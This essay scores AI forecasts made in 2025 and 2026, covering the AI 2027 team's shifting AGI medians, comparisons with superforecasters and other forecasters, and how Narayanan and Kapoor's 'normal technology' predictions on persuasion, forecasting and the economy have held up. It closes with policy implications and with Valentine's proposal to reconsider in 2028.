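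One of the AI Futures Project's intermediate predictions failed within three months. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these figures to an AI speed-up of 1.7. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3. But if the estimate is roughly right, the model predicted much too slow an acceleration.

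### How the expected dates have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
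|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's date moved about two years later and Lifland's four. According to Asterisk, Larsen's went from 2031 to 2033. Several newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing the new medians with 2027, which had been the team's most likely year. A forecaster's most likely year and median can be years apart even if the forecast hasn't changed. For example, someone who gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades has 2027 as the most likely year and a median in 2030. The team conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently.

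In 2026 the dates started moving earlier instead of later, but most of that year's headline dates are for narrower milestones, so they are hard to compare with those in the table. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly concerns the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median for that moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The "2030" date from November 2025 is for AI that can do everything, whereas the "2027" date from November 2026 is for AI that can do AI research, which the team expects to come first.

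The reversal is still real, because by April 2026 the medians for AGI had also moved about a year and a half earlier, which puts Kokotajlo's around the middle of 2029. The team's November 2026 figure for the same milestone is 35–65% before 2028, or roughly even odds, assuming nobody slows progress. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, then moved to 2027, then to 2030, and has since moved earlier again. These changes don't count against him, since a median should move when evidence arrives, but they do suggest that readers should expect the current date to move too.

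Other people who follow these questions have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because they think it requires data from outside the laboratory. The team's two predictions therefore need separate scores, since success on the first would leave much of the dispute about the second unresolved.

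### How AI 2027 has held up

It isn't obvious how to score a story like AI 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that on the most important points the team wrote what it thought most likely, though for dates people could debate whether that meant the median or the mode. A most likely year given without a probability can't be assigned a Brier score.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concluded that the quantities its authors could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead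 of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

By August the estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The qualitative predictions for mid-2026 did worse than those for the start of the year. In the story, the Chinese government is consolidating the country's AI projects by then, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this. In November the team calculated from METR's report that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the story predicts for five months later.

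The team graded its own forecasts, and the score depends on the method. In February it averaged the predictions within categories such as revenue and computing power, then combined the categories. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%, or 84% for the median prediction, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this method was a worse indicator and led with the lower figure from averaging by category.

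On the whole, outside forecasters did worse than *AI 2027*. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, predicting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

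Todd's forecasts were better than most but still underestimated the pace of progress. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many other forecasters probably did the same. The long list of errors is therefore less damning than it looks, because misjudging one trend can make twenty forecasts wrong. Likewise, twenty correct forecasts may all come from one good judgement about the trend.

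### What both sides expected by 2029

The joint essay in Asterisk grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where contributors from both camps looked for something in the next few years that they strongly disagreed about. To their surprise they didn't find it. They published shared forecasts instead, including these:

- AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do will probably not arrive before 2029.
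- In early 2029 the world will probably look much as it did in 2025, and AI will not be able to discover new science independently.
- By 2027 or 2028 it is possible that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks.
- Nobody in the group would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

The last two are nearly impossible to get wrong, because "possible" and "wouldn't be surprised" are compatible with any outcome. Percentages would have made them possible to score.

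The forecast about new science already looks wrong for mathematics. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by about 10,000 AI agents, that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof was OpenAI's answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. His own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, superforecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening in 2026 only a few months before it did, which is a Brier score of 0.90.

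Someone could still defend the joint forecast by reading "science" and "independent" narrowly. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it may not count as science, and the agents may not have been independent, since people at OpenAI chose the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The forecast has fared better so far in open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. But few people reading the essay in 2025 would have guessed that its forecast allowed for AI settling a famous open problem within a year. Both camps signed the essay, so the error doesn't favour either.

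The agreement about 2029 also no longer holds. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted it "only barely" at the time, and a year later their team gave even odds to something very similar arriving before 2028.

### The normal technology predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did.

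This result is as clear as such results get on the comparison with trained humans. It doesn't refute the prediction as worded, because the prediction concerns people acting "against their own interest", and someone who gives to a good charity may not have done that. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to earlier tests. But their reason for the prediction looks weaker, since they had thought there was little room to improve on what skilled people achieve, and a threefold difference is a large improvement. A fair test would use a request that nearly everyone would regret granting, such as handing over a password, and would set beforehand how large an advantage counts as "meaningful".

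Recent evidence also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting world events. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to equal people, so a clear and lasting lead would refute them, but nobody has shown one yet. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are the ones that bear on policy.

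The economic predictions have held up much better. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported, and Census Bureau figures in Fortune show that only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Todd finds no large effect on output or employment so far. There are some hints of change, though. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, and name AI as a possible cause. AI use at work is also spreading a little faster than most forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks, while a typical forecast was 4%.

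However, a quiet economy in 2026 is weak evidence for the normal technology view over its rival, because supporters of both views predicted one. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree that AI will spread gradually and behave as a normal technology until it approaches the level of top humans at everything. Economic data can distinguish the two views only after that point.

### Whether the errors lean towards the policies

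If Kokotajlo's team had exaggerated to get a slowdown, we would expect its forecasts to be too fast, especially on the questions that frighten people. If Narayanan and Kapoor had played AI down to prevent drastic regulation, we would expect theirs to be too slow. At first sight, the results fit both patterns. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year and a half, and Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about persuasion and forecasting look too cautious.

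But forecasters with no such motive made the same mistakes. In a 2025 survey, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%, so people can overestimate progress on that test without wanting to alarm anyone. The scenario's revenue figure for 2026 was too low, and its authors had said from the start that the story moved faster than their median forecasts. On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor erred in the same direction as the superforecasters and a thousand AI researchers, most of whom had no policy to defend.

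The revisions to *AI 2027* are better evidence than its errors of whether its forecasts were sincere. Its authors publicly moved their dates later through the second half of 2025, when it was getting a great deal of attention. Someone writing to scare people would have had good reason to keep quiet. When a commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* asked whether the authors had honestly thought the timeline was so short, one of them replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short", and added that it had since lengthened by about a year. Mowshowitz also wants more time before superintelligence, yet expects it later than the team does.

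None of this rules out a subtler bias. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge in their August update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views when they chose the model's settings, though they tried not to look at the results first. The November update came out quickly because of "the urgency of the topic", with a warning that it might contain errors. A finding that AI was slower than expected might not have seemed as urgent. To check for such bias, the team could choose the settings, have someone else run the model, and publish the results, whatever they are, on a date fixed in advance.

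Readers can also introduce a bias that no forecaster has. A commenter on the same post defended the attention given to short timelines, arguing that those are the futures in which people need to act now. Another replied that alarming dates spread for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. If a hundred people publish honest forecasts and the public remembers the five most dramatic, those five will tend to predict events too early.

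I think the evidence so far counts against deliberate exaggeration by either side, but is too limited to show much about unconscious exaggeration. Eighteen months of closely related questions amount to only a few independent tests.

### What the scores imply for policy

A good score for *AI 2027* on the speed of AI progress is a reason to raise the probability of very powerful AI in the argument for a slowdown. It is not evidence that a treaty would hold or that researchers would use the delay well, since no two governments have tried such a treaty. *AI 2027*'s wrong forecast about China is more relevant here than its accurate forecast of revenue, because Plan A depends on predicting what governments will do, and the team's record on that is shorter and worse than its record on technology.

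Narayanan and Kapoor have been right so far about slow adoption, and anyone planning for mass unemployment in 2026 would have done better to listen to them. But their case against restricting who can build AI hardly depends on slow adoption, so being right about adoption does little to support it.

A slowdown would make the claims about speed untestable, but it would let observers score the claims about policy. They could see whether China slowed too, whether inspectors found hidden chips, whether power became more concentrated, and whether safety research made progress. Each camp has opinions about all of these, but neither has published them as probabilities with dates. Such forecasts would be much more useful if written down before any agreement than after it.

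### Fixing a date to reconsider

In mid-2025 Valentine, a writer on LessWrong, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people worried about AI doom should "pause and seriously reconsider" if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspected that a general sense of dread, rooted in people's own lives, made the danger always seem imminent, and that in 2028 the community would push its dates back and carry on. The post compares the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls below a price the owner chose while still calm.

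Valentine saw this difficulty with *AI 2027*. If nothing terrible has happened by 2028, someone can say that the forecast was wrong, or that it went viral and worked. Valentine asked people to say beforehand how they would tell these two explanations apart, and admitted having no precise definition of "basically like it does today".

Several commenters thought 2028 was the wrong year. One wrote that most people with fairly short timelines expected AGI between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with about 80% of published predictions. Another suggested 2032 or 2034, because companies will probably have to slow their spending on computing power by around 2030. This commenter thought that if AI still hadn't transformed the world by then, that would be real evidence of a longer wait.

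They were right in 2025, but the date has become a better one since. Suppose someone thought the two camps' views equally plausible, and that the takeover camp gave a 25% chance to AGI by January 2028 while the normal technology camp gave 1%. If AGI hasn't arrived, the probability that the takeover camp has the better view falls from 50% to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.99) ≈ 43%,

which is hardly a reason to change one's life. With a 50% chance, near the middle of the November 2026 range, it falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.99), or about 34%. That would be worth a serious rethink about timing, though it would say much less about whether AGI is dangerous when it does come.

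Both calculations assume that nobody slows AI down in the meantime. If a substantial slowdown begins in, say, spring 2027, checking the forecasts in January 2028 will test very little, and people who agreed to reconsider then should postpone the date by the length of the slowdown.
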